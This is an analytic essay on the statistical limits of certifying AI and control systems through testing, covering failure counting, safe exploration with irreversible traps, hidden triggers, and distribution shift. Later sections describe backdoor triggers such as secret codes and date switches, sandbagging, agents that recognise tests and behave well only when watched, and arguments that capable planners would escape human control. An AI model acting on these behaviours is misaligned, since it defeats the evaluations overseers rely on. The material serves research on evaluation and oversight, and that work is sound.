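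This kind of evidence is also hard to turn into a number. Littlewood writes that there is surprisingly little data on how reliable programs from a particular development process are, and that even such data would describe only the average program. At Sizewell B, experts weighed the development process, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code. They concluded that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 1,000, but not the one in 10,000 that the plant had originally required. Engineers then re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

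### What the count assumes

The rule of three and the Bayesian calculations both assume that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use, that the tester notices every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout.

Repeated conditions are a common way to lose independence. Suppose a tester runs 300,000 simulated shifts by repeating each of 30,000 starting conditions ten times, and the controller always behaves the same way in the same condition. The repeats add no information, so the test supports a limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. Trials can also influence one another if something carries over between them, and restarting the computer does not always prevent this. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to generate random numbers.

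The test conditions must also closely match the conditions of use. In some industrial software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that disables the normal function. That combination may never appear in the software's operating history. If it occurs once in 10,000 shifts at a new plant, the software will fail at least that often there, however long its failure-free record elsewhere. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

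A clean record is weaker evidence if the checker misses some failures. A checker that detects only one failure in ten needs ten times as many clean trials to support the same limit on the failure rate. If nobody knows what share of failures the checker detects, the record supports no limit. Good checking can also take up most of the computing time. In Ashmore's set-up, the program under test could handle about a million cases per second on one core, but checking the answers reduced this to 320.

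The last assumption, that the system stays the same, conflicts with normal engineering practice. When a test reveals a fault, the developers fix it, and the repair may introduce a worse one. Littlewood points out that earlier results place no limit on how much harm a bad repair can do. He suggests the cautious approach of treating the repaired program as new and counting only the clean trials since the last change.

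Waymo's mileage, for example, includes many releases of its software. The company pools the miles because splitting them by release would make the comparisons less precise, and it evaluates each new release by other methods. The pooled figures show how the service has performed overall. If a new release had driven 20 million miles without a fatal crash, its own record would support only an upper limit of 15 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

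Under Littlewood's rule, if the reactor explodes on simulated shift 299,000, the developers must restart the count from zero after repairing the controller. If the test plan had allowed for one failure, they could instead leave the controller unchanged and extend the test to 474,000 shifts, but they would then be releasing a controller with a known way of blowing up the reactor.

As in tests of average output, each new version adds another chance of a misleading result. To keep the overall chance of passing a dangerous controller at 5% for up to 20 versions, the tester must require about 600,000 clean shifts from each version, or nearly 550 years of operation at a single plant.

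## Learning by trial when some mistakes cannot be undone

Counting failures works only if testing can continue after one. A plan of 474,000 shifts that allows for one explosion therefore requires a replacement reactor. An agent that learns on real equipment also needs that equipment to be replaceable, because it learns which actions are bad partly by taking them. If one of those actions destroys the only reactor, no more data can be collected, however many trials were planned.

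### Two valves without labels

Suppose the plant has two unlabelled valves and makes 50 units a shift while both stay shut. In one possible plant, opening valve A connects a spare heat exchanger and permanently raises output to 100 units a shift, while opening valve B floods the reactor and ends production for good. In the other possible plant, the valves are swapped. The controller cannot tell which plant it is in before opening a valve.

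A controller that must open a valve opens A first with probability q. It ruins the first plant with probability 1 − q and the second with probability q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the chance of ruin is at least one half in at least one of the plants. A controller that opens neither valve ruins neither plant but gives up 50 units a shift in both. No rule yields more than 50 units a shift averaged over the two plants, while a controller that knew which valve to open would get 100.

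In the comparison of heating programmes, more tries eventually distinguished two similar plants. Here the two plants produce identical data until a valve opens, so the controller cannot tell them apart however many shifts it runs with both valves shut. It has to open a valve to learn more, and the first one it opens has an even chance of causing the loss.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version with two actions, one of which leads to a state where the agent receives no reward from then on. Such a state is a trap, meaning that nothing the agent does afterwards can lead to a good outcome.

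### How standard theory avoids traps

Many learning guarantees assume an episodic setting, in which the agent is reset after each episode, even one that ends in catastrophe. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. Lattimore and colleagues note that without discounting, some assumption of this kind is necessary to bound an agent's regret, which is its total shortfall compared with the best policy.

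Discounting makes such an assumption unnecessary, but only because it limits how much a permanent loss can count. With γ = 0.99, losing the plant forever reduces the discounted return by at most 100 units, the value of one flawless shift.

Sample complexity also hides the loss because it counts mistakes relative to the best policy from the controller's current state. Once the reactor has flooded, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal. A controller that floods it by opening the wrong valve at its first step therefore makes only one mistake, while a careful one might make thousands before it has learned how the plant works. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some environment classes, the algorithm with the lowest sample complexity would go directly into a trap. They consider these classes unrealistic and attribute the problem to the criterion, since jumping into a trap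 is clearly a bad choice by any realistic measure.

Algorithms built for these settings can be dangerous elsewhere. Kosoy notes that learners with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose a controller picks one of ten actions at random 1% of the time, and once per shift it faces a situation where one of the ten is fatal. It will take the fatal action by chance once in 1,000 shifts on average, or about once in 11 months at three shifts a day.

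### What endless exploration leads to

An agent might explore more cleverly than this, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that cleverness does not help if the agent must be strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that in every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, the agent's shortfall from the best policy, measured from its current situation, tends to zero with probability 1. The standard is lenient, because an agent in a trap meets it.

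The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible as long as some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated.

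To see why, suppose the controller has tried a certain ten-step venting sequence 20 times, found it useless and given it up. There is a computable plant that behaves identically up to that point, but where the 21st try brings maximal reward forever. The controller's experience is the same in both plants, so it would give up in the second one too and fall short of the best policy from then on. An agent that meets the standard in every computable environment must therefore try every such sequence infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If the sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the controller each time, the chance of surviving 300 tries is about 5%, and it goes to zero as the tries continue.

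The theorem needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already earns nearly the maximum reward loses almost nothing by ignoring such possibilities. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss try everything even without this assumption. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose shortfall tends to zero only on average over time. It applies to dangers that stay accessible in situations that continue to take up a positive share of the agent's time.

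The theorem gives no time by which the destruction must happen. An agent can space its risky tries further and further apart, so it might outlast any given plant. Incapacity can also be harmless. If a mechanical lock makes an explosion impossible, that event is inaccessible, but the controller may lose nothing. Cohen and colleagues accept that "incapacitated" would be the wrong word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity before destruction became inaccessible to it.

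An engineer could also object that the environment class includes plants where the 21st venting brings endless reward, which nobody who knows chemistry expects. An agent that excludes such plants in advance has no reason to keep venting, but excluding them requires prior knowledge that the agent cannot get from trials.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and never testing it. An agent that weighs the odds can also stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while a second action either gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or never gives any. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to "never". Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing,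 the probability it assigns to "never" rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, compared with 0.5 for staying with the safe action, so the agent stops trying the second action, even though it may miss a permanent gain.

### Asking a mentor

If someone already knows which valve is safe, the controller can learn from that person instead of trying the valves itself. Cohen and colleagues construct an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero.

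Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and did better on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The guarantee does not cover everything Mentee does, and they warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

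Kosoy proves a bound for an agent that chooses among N hypotheses, each describing the advisor and the environment, a finite-state MDP. The advisor must never enter a trap and, in every state, must take a best action with probability at least some small ε. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that is best under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them. If not, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor. In the two-valve example, the agent would delegate until the advisor opened a valve, and that single observation would identify the plant.

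When the effective horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on regret as a share of the maximum value falls to a tenth, while the typical number of delegations grows at most about tenfold. But with 50 hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who picks a best action 10% of the time, the regret bound is informative only if the horizon exceeds about 1.2 trillion decisions, assuming that an unspecified constant in the formula equals 1. The plant would take 11 million years to make that many decisions. The theorem gives only an upper bound on regret, so the algorithm may do much better, but nobody could use the theorem to certify the controller.

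A finite list of hypotheses lets the agent rule out dangers it has never encountered. Without such a list, asking a mentor for help can be ineffective. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step and aim to maximise the product of these payoffs. They prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe also tends to zero, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

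The construction divides the range of inputs into many narrow bands and sets which of two actions is safe independently in each. Suppose there are 10,000 temperature bands, and the wrong action carries a one-in-40,000 risk of catastrophe on average. Over a million decisions, a controller that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 bands and has to guess in the rest. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly one in 77,000.

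The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure the complexity of this class by its VC dimension, as for alarm rules, and assume that inputs are not too concentrated in a small region. Alternatively, they use a stricter measure of complexity and drop that assumption. Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks tend to zero.

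This requires an action that is safe in one situation to be nearly as safe in similar ones. Whether that holds depends on how the agent measures similarity, and temperature alone would have been a poor measure at T2.

The number of questions also depends heavily on how many quantities describe a situation. With n quantities and T steps, it grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps would require about 100,000 questions with one quantity and 845,000 with 20. A controller with 20 sensors could spend most of its first million decisions asking questions. An operator would have to be available throughout.

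The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to MDPs with irreversible changes and infinitely many states, where the agent must also earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state and acts independently, so if the agent falls into a trap, its later losses still count as regret. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. But the standard is still the mentor's performance, so if the mentor would eventually flood the reactor, the controller may do so too. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, because the advisor only has to be safe and occasionally right.

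### Practising on a copy

In a simulator, a controller can flood the reactor a million times without doing any damage. The simulator resets after each loss that would be permanent in a real plant, so all the episodic results apply again. Simulation alone cannot solve the two-valve problem, though, because the programmer has to decide which simulated valve floods the reactor. If the programmer guesses, the controller learns the guess and still has an even chance of flooding the real reactor.

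The information has to come from design drawings, chemistry or an expendable copy. Investigators used such a copy when they heated T2's mixture in sealed cells. A simulator based only on the company's own laboratory batches would have had no data on the second reaction.

Kosoy has in mind tasks such as surgery, rescue and controlling a spaceship, for which a simulation may not capture every detail of the physical world. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to set up a child's surroundings so that she can recover from almost any mistake, in the hope that she will recognise the fatal ones by the time she is on her own.

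### Staying within a limit while learning

Some limits allow the agent to experiment. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell discuss two algorithms that respect such limits when the agent does not initially know the constraints. Both require a known policy that satisfies the limit by some margin, periodic resets, and observations of the safety costs.

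Suppose the plant may vent at most 10 units of gas per shift on average, and no shift can vent more than 100. A known policy vents 6, and a new one might vent 100. If the controller uses the new policy on a random 4.3% of shifts and the known one on the rest, the average stays within 10 even in the worst case. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the new policy's average venting to within 5 units takes about 740 shifts under that policy. At this rate, collecting them takes more than 17,000 shifts in total, or about 16 years. If the new policy then turns out to vent at most 15, the controller can use it on 44% of shifts and learn faster.

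Allowing no excess over the limit also takes more data than allowing a small one. If an excess of one unit is acceptable, the controller needs to know the average venting only to within one unit, which takes about 18,400 shifts. If no excess is acceptable, the controller has to aim below the limit by its margin of error b. It can do so by using the known policy, which vents 4 units less than the limit, on a share b/4 of shifts. Each of those shifts may lose up to 100 units of output, so the average loss is up to 25b. Keeping that loss to one unit requires b = 0.04, which raises the number of shifts 625-fold to 11.5 million. If the known policy vented only 2 units less than the limit, four times as many shifts would be needed.

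If the limit is zero explosions, the learner cannot use any shifts to try a policy that might cause one, because running a safe policy on the other shifts cannot compensate for that risk. A limit on average harm allows the learner some mistakes, but a claim that it never fails does not.

### Certificates for an agent that keeps changing

Suppose the controller completes 300,000 shifts without an explosion, but updates its policy after every shift. The record then covers 300,000 different policies, but not the one about to run. It supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the average failure probability of the policies that ran was below one in 100,000. It does not limit the next policy's failure probability, because a single update can change how the controller responds to weakened cooling. Even one update therefore invalidates the certificate, unless something other than the record limits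 what an update can do.

The developers could instead test a frozen copy of each new version, as in the plan for 20 versions. If they don't know how many versions will follow, they might allow a chance of 0.03/n² of passing a dangerous version n, because these chances add up to less than 5% however many versions there are. For a failure limit of one in 100,000, the first version needs about 350,000 clean shifts and the thousandth about 1.7 million. The number of clean shifts needed per version grows only with the logarithm of n.

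Scrivens (2026), in the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that screening repeated changes faces a harder limit. A system proposes a sequence of changes, and a gate accepts or rejects each one using measured features. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. The developers want the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that total risk is limited, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. Scrivens proves that they cannot have both if δₙ falls at least as fast as c/nᵖ for some p above 1.

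The proof uses Hölder's inequality to show that TPRₙ is at most C × δₙ^β, where β is less than 1 and C depends on how much the features of safe and unsafe changes differ. For a suitable β, these bounds also have a finite sum. If the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, and the δₙ add up to 1, the TPRₙ add up to at most about 9 over 100 steps and 87 over a million.

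The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any set of feature values that safe changes can produce also has a positive chance of coming from unsafe ones. It also assumes that the difference between the two distributions stays bounded across steps. Testing frozen copies for longer and longer violates the second assumption. The schedule 0.03/n² falls as fast as the theorem requires, yet a controller that can never explode passes every time, because longer tests better distinguish it from a dangerous one. The result therefore applies to gates that get about the same amount of information on every change, such as a fixed set of tests. Scrivens also excludes some risk schedules that fall more slowly, and notes that the result may not hold when changes come from a discrete set.

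Scrivens proposes a way around the limit that does not rely on testing alone. If a verified controller has a safety margin m, and changing its parameters by a distance x reduces the margin by at most Lx, then every controller within a distance m/L is safe, and a gate that accepts only those controllers never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens presents this as an advantage of verification over classification, but the gate is itself a yes-or-no test on the parameters. It works because there are no unsafe changes within that distance to overlap with the safe ones.

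Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model, and defined a change as safe if it less than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. All 50 sampled changes within the permitted distance were safe. Those samples alone support only an upper limit of about 6% on the share of unsafe changes. The stronger claim that no change within that distance is unsafe depends on L, which Scrivens estimated from random probes and multiplied by five as a precaution. The rule also keeps the system within m/L of the originally verified controller. The system can accept changes indefinitely, but an improvement outside that distance requires a new verification.

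## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

A certificate can lose its value when operating conditions change, even if the controller stays the same. Suppose the developers test the controller at a plant cooled by water from a cold river, and then install it at a plant where the river is often warm. Warm water weakens the cooling, but this controller keeps heating anyway. Its clean shifts at the first plant are almost no evidence about its safety at the second.

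A trigger is a condition under which a system behaves unsafely. Its frequency is q_test in testing and q_use in use. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and the harm gap L is the average harm in trials with the trigger minus the average harm in trials without it. Here the trigger is warm cooling water, and L is 1 if every shift with warm water ends in an explosion and no harm occurs on any other shift.

### Random tests that miss the trigger

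Vishal Srivastava's preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* applies the two-environment argument to such a trigger. It compares a safe system with one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. A tester runs n random trials on one of the two systems and estimates its average harm in use.

All n trials miss the trigger with probability (1 − q_test)^n, and the two systems then produce the same results. Their average harm in use differs by at least q_use × L. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two averages is therefore off by at least half that amount. Since identical results lead to the same estimate, whichever side it falls on is wrong for one of the two systems. If both systems are equally likely, the tester ends up on the wrong side with probability at least (1 − q_test)^n/2. For at least one of them,

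expected error ≥ (q_use × L/4) × (1 − q_test)^n

Suppose warm water occurs in one shift in a million at the first plant and one in ten at the second, and the tester runs 100,000 shifts at the first. The chance that none of them has warm water is 90%, and the bound is about 0.023. The true average harm at the second plant is 0.1 for the unsafe controller and zero for the safe one. A tester who sees no warm water would normally report a figure close to zero, which is off by about 0.1 if the controller is unsafe. The bound is lower than this error partly because it also covers testers who hedge by reporting a figure in between, and partly because it is loose, since adding the two errors directly, without the midpoint, gives a bound twice as large.

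The rule of three gives an upper limit of three explosions per 100,000 shifts, based on the same 100,000 shifts without an explosion. That limit is correct for the first plant, but at the second plant the controller would cause an explosion about every three days.

More random tests help only when n approaches 1/q_test. It takes about 3 million shifts to have a 95% chance of including at least one with warm water, and if the river at the first plant is never warm, no number is enough. A tester who knows that no condition is more than r times as frequent in use as in testing can still certify the controller, because its failure rate in use is then at most r times its rate in testing. The tester then needs r times as many shifts without a failure. For a limit of one explosion in 100,000 shifts, r = 10 raises the number from 300,000 to 3 million. In the example r is 100,000, so the tester would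 need 30 billion shifts.

Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow and whose buyer lives where it snows constantly. He notes that his bounds concern worst-case systems and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain hidden triggers. In deriving them, he also assumes that the unsafe system can be told apart from a safe one only when the trigger is present. A controller that mishandles warm water might also heat slightly too fast in cold water, and ordinary tests could detect that.

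### Testers who choose their inputs

A tester who suspects that warm cooling water makes the controller fail can warm the water in a simulator instead of waiting for it to happen, and one simulated shift is enough to reveal the failure. Choosing the inputs helps greatly if the tester can guess the trigger.

To remove this advantage, Srivastava hides the trigger behind a hash function, a formula that assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The system misbehaves on inputs whose number is below q_test. However cleverly the tester picks the inputs, each new one has the same chance of being a trigger, so n tries find one with probability at most n × q_test. The worst-case expected error is then at least

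(q_test × L/4) × (1 − n × q_test)

With the same q_test and n as before, this is about two in ten million, 100,000 times less than the bound for random tests. It is this small because the hash scatters the triggers evenly over all inputs, including those that occur in use. A trigger that is rare in every test the tester could design is therefore, on average, just as rare in use and does little harm.

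Srivastava concludes that q_use can be much larger than q_test against a tester who can choose inputs only if the environment in use has privileged information. He constructs a case with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the system misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random pairs almost never match. Someone with the key can start from any first part and work out a matching second part, so every input in use can be a trigger. The tester must also be unable to compute the function, since otherwise they could easily pick a second part and calculate the first.

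This construction assumes that such functions exist, which is unproven, but a secret password has the same effect without that assumption. If a controller misbehaves only when it receives a particular 40-digit code, a billion tests have a one in 10³¹ chance of including that code, while a saboteur who knows the code can send it on every shift.

Test conditions can differ from conditions of use without anyone intending it, because testers may overlook a condition that is common in use or be unable to reproduce it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, mentions agents that act harmlessly until a predetermined date, by which time they are already in use. q_test is zero in every test before that date, and q_use is one after it. A tester who thinks of this can set the agent's clock forward, provided the agent has no other way of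 telling the date.

### Looking inside the system

Testers with access to a system's internals might be able to see whether a trigger is active. Srivastava models this with a probe that examines the internal state on each input and reports either "trigger" or "no trigger". The probe's quality g is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate average harm in use to within e, with a chance of error of at most δ, he states that it is enough to collect

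(18/(g²e²)) × ln(12/δ)

samples from use and the same number from testing. A probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases has g = 0.8. With e = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives about 1.5 million samples of each kind.

Assuming that the tester has samples from use removes most of the original problem. If the harm in each sample is visible, the tester can average it, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 18,400 samples give the same accuracy without a probe. The theorem also assumes that the tester knows how accurate the probe is, which is hard to establish for a trigger that nobody has seen.

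The step that corrects the harm estimates for the probe's errors also contains an algebra mistake. Suppose the trigger is present in a tenth of uses and always causes harm, so the true average harm is 0.1. With the 90% probe and unlimited data from use, Srivastava's formulas give 0.012. The bound for random tests does not depend on this step, but the bound for probes is unreliable as written.

### Many known environments

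Once a tester knows about warm water, allowing for it takes little extra testing. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) calculates how many tests are needed to estimate a system's average harm to within ε in every environment where it will run, given a complete list of those environments. If m environments have no conditions in common, this takes on the order of m/ε² tests, about as many as testing them one by one would take. Estimating only the harm in the worst environment is no easier, because the tester does not know in advance which one that is.

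If the environments overlap, the same tests can serve for all of them. The tester draws conditions from a mixture q and weights each result by p/q, where p is the probability of that condition in the environment of interest. A condition that is twice as common at one plant as in the tests counts double for that plant. This is importance sampling again, and large weights make the average noisy. Wu and colleagues measure this noise with the χ²-radius,

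V = min over q of max over p of E_q[(p/q − 1)²]

so that 1 + V is the average squared weight for the least favourable environment under the best mixture. Their method needs a number of tests of order

(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

When a tester uses shifts from the cold-river plant to estimate harm at the warm-river plant, each shift with warm water has a weight of 100,000, and the average squared weight is about 10,000. The tester therefore needs about 10,000 times as many shifts as when testing at the warm-river plant. If half of the test shifts use warm water, the average squared weight is 1.64 for the warm-river plant and 2 for the cold-river plant.

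The number of environments then hardly matters. Suppose 1,000 plants differ only in how often each of ten kinds of weather occurs. If the tester runs equally many shifts in each kind, no weight exceeds 10, so 1 + V is at most 10. Testing all 1,000 plants together therefore takes about a hundredth as many tests as testing each one separately. The number of environments can even be infinite. If a plant has 100 sensors that fail independently, all with the same unknown probability, the tests must cover every possible value of that probability, but the number of tests grows only with the square root of the number of sensors, ignoring logarithmic factors.

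Wu and colleagues also prove that on the order of V/ε² tests are necessary, assuming that no environment puts much more weight on very rare conditions than the tests do. They leave open whether the bound holds without that assumption.

All these results require the complete list, including how often each condition occurs in each environment. Wu and colleagues assume the tester has this information and leave partly known lists to future work. The calculation omits any trigger missing from the list, however large q_use is.

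### Claims about every task

Wu and colleagues prove that testing can fail to verify claims about every input, as opposed to claims about averages, even if the system is very simple. Suppose a program reads a 64-bit number and either never fails or fails on a block of 2,000,001 consecutive numbers somewhere in the range. Even 2.3 trillion tests, however they are chosen, are too few to estimate the number of failures to within a million with probability 2/3. Most of the time the tests miss the block entirely, so they can't distinguish the program that fails from the one that never does.

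The failing program needs only two comparisons, with the first and last numbers in the block. Knowing that a program is short therefore does not help the tester, even if the number of tests far exceeds the length of the program.

Wu and colleagues give an example where a different kind of knowledge does help. A parity rule determines whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the tester knows that a program computes some parity rule, a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. Twenty tests then support a claim about all 2⁶⁴ inputs, but only because the tester knew beforehand that the program could not fail on just a small block of them.

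### Agents that recognise tests

Every test differs from use in that somebody is testing the system. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise when it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to appear less dangerous. In a test of its ability to help with biological weapons or break into computers, for example, it might deliberately do badly to avoid retraining or withdrawal. Researchers call this sandbagging.

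Here the trigger is the system's conclusion that it is in real use. The frequency q_test is the share of tests that it mistakes for real use, and q_use is the share of real uses that it recognises as real. Suppose a language model takes 90% of tests and 60% of real conversations to be tests. If it misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use, it can misbehave in 10% of tests and 40% of real conversations. Its failure rate in use is then about four times its rate in testing, and a tester can compensate by running four times as many trials.

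The 90% recognition rate would not be enough for this calculation. A model that treated every conversation as a test would recognise 100% of tests and also behave well in every real conversation. Measuring evaluation awareness therefore requires a comparison with real use.

The correction also fails if recognition depends on the stakes. A model might rarely recognise routine coding tests, yet recognise every test that offers it a chance to copy itself to another computer. Its average recognition rate could then be low even though q_test for the behaviour that matters is zero.

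Researchers can measure whether a model recognises a test by asking it whether a given transcript comes from one, or by counting how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Asking may draw the model's attention to signs it would otherwise have ignored, and a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. Neither method measures conduct, because a model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Questionnaires that describe a situation and ask what the model would do are even less direct evidence of conduct, because the model only has to give the answer people want.

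A more direct approach is to run the same tasks with and without the signs of a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of runs with the signs and 3% of runs without them. About 770 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. But testers can only remove the signs they know about. If the model relies on a sign they missed, it identifies both sets of runs as tests, and the comparison shows no difference even if the model behaves much worse in use.

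*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluations that ignore this kind of strategy are likely to become uninformative, and proposes game theory as a way to analyse them. In a very simple model, an agent believes with probability t that it is in a test. A forbidden action gains it G in real use and costs it D in a test, so the action pays if

(1 − t) × G > t × D

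or equivalently if t is below G/(G + D). If G is ten times D, the agent acts unless it is more than 91% sure that it is in a test. An agent that is 99% sure in tests and 50% sure in use would pass every test and then misbehave. If it cannot tell the two apart, it acts the same way in both, and the tests are informative.

Developers can use the same calculation to prevent harm by making real use look like a test. An agent that is 95% sure during real use that it is in a test would still behave well. This works only until the agent finds a reliable sign of real use, and its good behaviour until then is no evidence of what it would do afterwards.

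### Dangerous or uninformative tests

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that some agents might be impossible to test safely and usefully. The argument concerns long-term planning agents. According to Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen for a Center for AI Policy podcast, the article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

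The argument first assumes that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a reason to escape human control. If people give it the goal of maximising reward and can later withhold that reward, it can expect more reward by removing them from control. In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind a more careful version of this step. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring high reward, and it must not lose much by trying this. Some course of action must also lead to a successful takeover. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be benign, but says nobody knows how to build one.

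The next premise is that a tester can only find out whether an agent would take a chance to escape by giving it one. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the research centre where Cohen worked, describes the problem as how to learn whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance. If the chance is real, the agent may take it and people may be unable to regain control, so the test itself could lead into a trap, in the sense used in earlier sections.

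If a test uses a fake opportunity to misbehave, it is informative only if the agent believes the opportunity is real. An agent that recognizes the fake, and knows it will be released only if it passes, has a reason to behave well. Safe and unsafe agents then both pass, so q_test is zero. The factor (1 − q_test)^n stays at 1, and the bound for random tests does not fall however many trials the tester runs.

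Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to uncover dangerous tendencies in such agents and that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable ones. Whether this prohibition is justified depends not only on the limits of testing but also on how likely the agents are to be dangerous and how the possible harm, which Cohen and colleagues take to include human extinction, compares with the benefits people would give up.

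Parts of the argument are older. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) points out that the tests needed to find out whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe, and expects agents that recognise a test to try to take control of the test environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how even a simulated test could do harm, because an agent that has real-world goals and works out that it is in a simulation could choose simulated actions that manipulate the people watching. It proposes defining the agent's goal in terms of the simulation, but an agent released to pursue a goal in the real world would then have a different goal from the one it had in the test.

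### Partial tests and weaker predecessors

A tester could give an agent limited freedom, for example by leaving a password in a file that the agent has no permission to read. The password is a real temptation, but using it does little damage if it opens nothing important. An agent that uses it has shown that it breaks rules, so limited tests can expose some unsafe agents. Passing is weaker evidence, because an agent with a long-term goal has reason to ignore a small gain if taking it would reveal its intentions. The agents that fail are therefore more likely to be the impatient ones.

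Osogami proposes extending an agent's freedom step by step. If people know from experience that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, they may let the agent take T actions in a row without supervision. This assumes that one more action adds little risk. But a plan that needs 1,000 actions can look harmless for the first 999, like the program that counts down before it performs a forbidden operation. The approach is also slow. Extending the limit from 100 actions to 1,000, one at a time and with 300,000 clean runs at each length, would take 270 million runs. Osogami writes that nobody can be certain that sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions remain low-risk, and he wants to prohibit such sequences.

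Developers could also test agents that are too weak to escape and draw conclusions about their successors. Cohen replies that tricking agents works only until one of them recognises the trick. Hundreds of papers could show that a method works on the most advanced agents of the day, he says, and all of them would be irrelevant to an agent that recognises the test. This resembles extrapolating from debugging records to flight software, except that here there is a known reason why the trend may break.

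The reply is strongest if agents suddenly gain the ability to recognise tests. If the ability develops gradually, some agents will recognise tests before they can escape or hide this recognition, and testers can observe how their behaviour changes. Those changes would give developers some warning that their tests were becoming less useful. They would not show what a more capable agent would do once it could recognise every test, so Cohen's objection to certifying such an agent would remain.

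A prohibition also requires a way to decide which agents are too capable. According to Osogami, the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the computing power used in training. Osogami objects that newer agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation done while they are running. Two agents with the same training could therefore differ greatly in how well they plan.

### Agents without long-term goals

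The argument does not apply to every capable system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives protein-structure prediction, chess and cancer detection as examples of narrow systems that are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. It also suggests that any plan to take control of humanity would probably be complex and take a long time, which makes the ability to plan over long periods especially dangerous.

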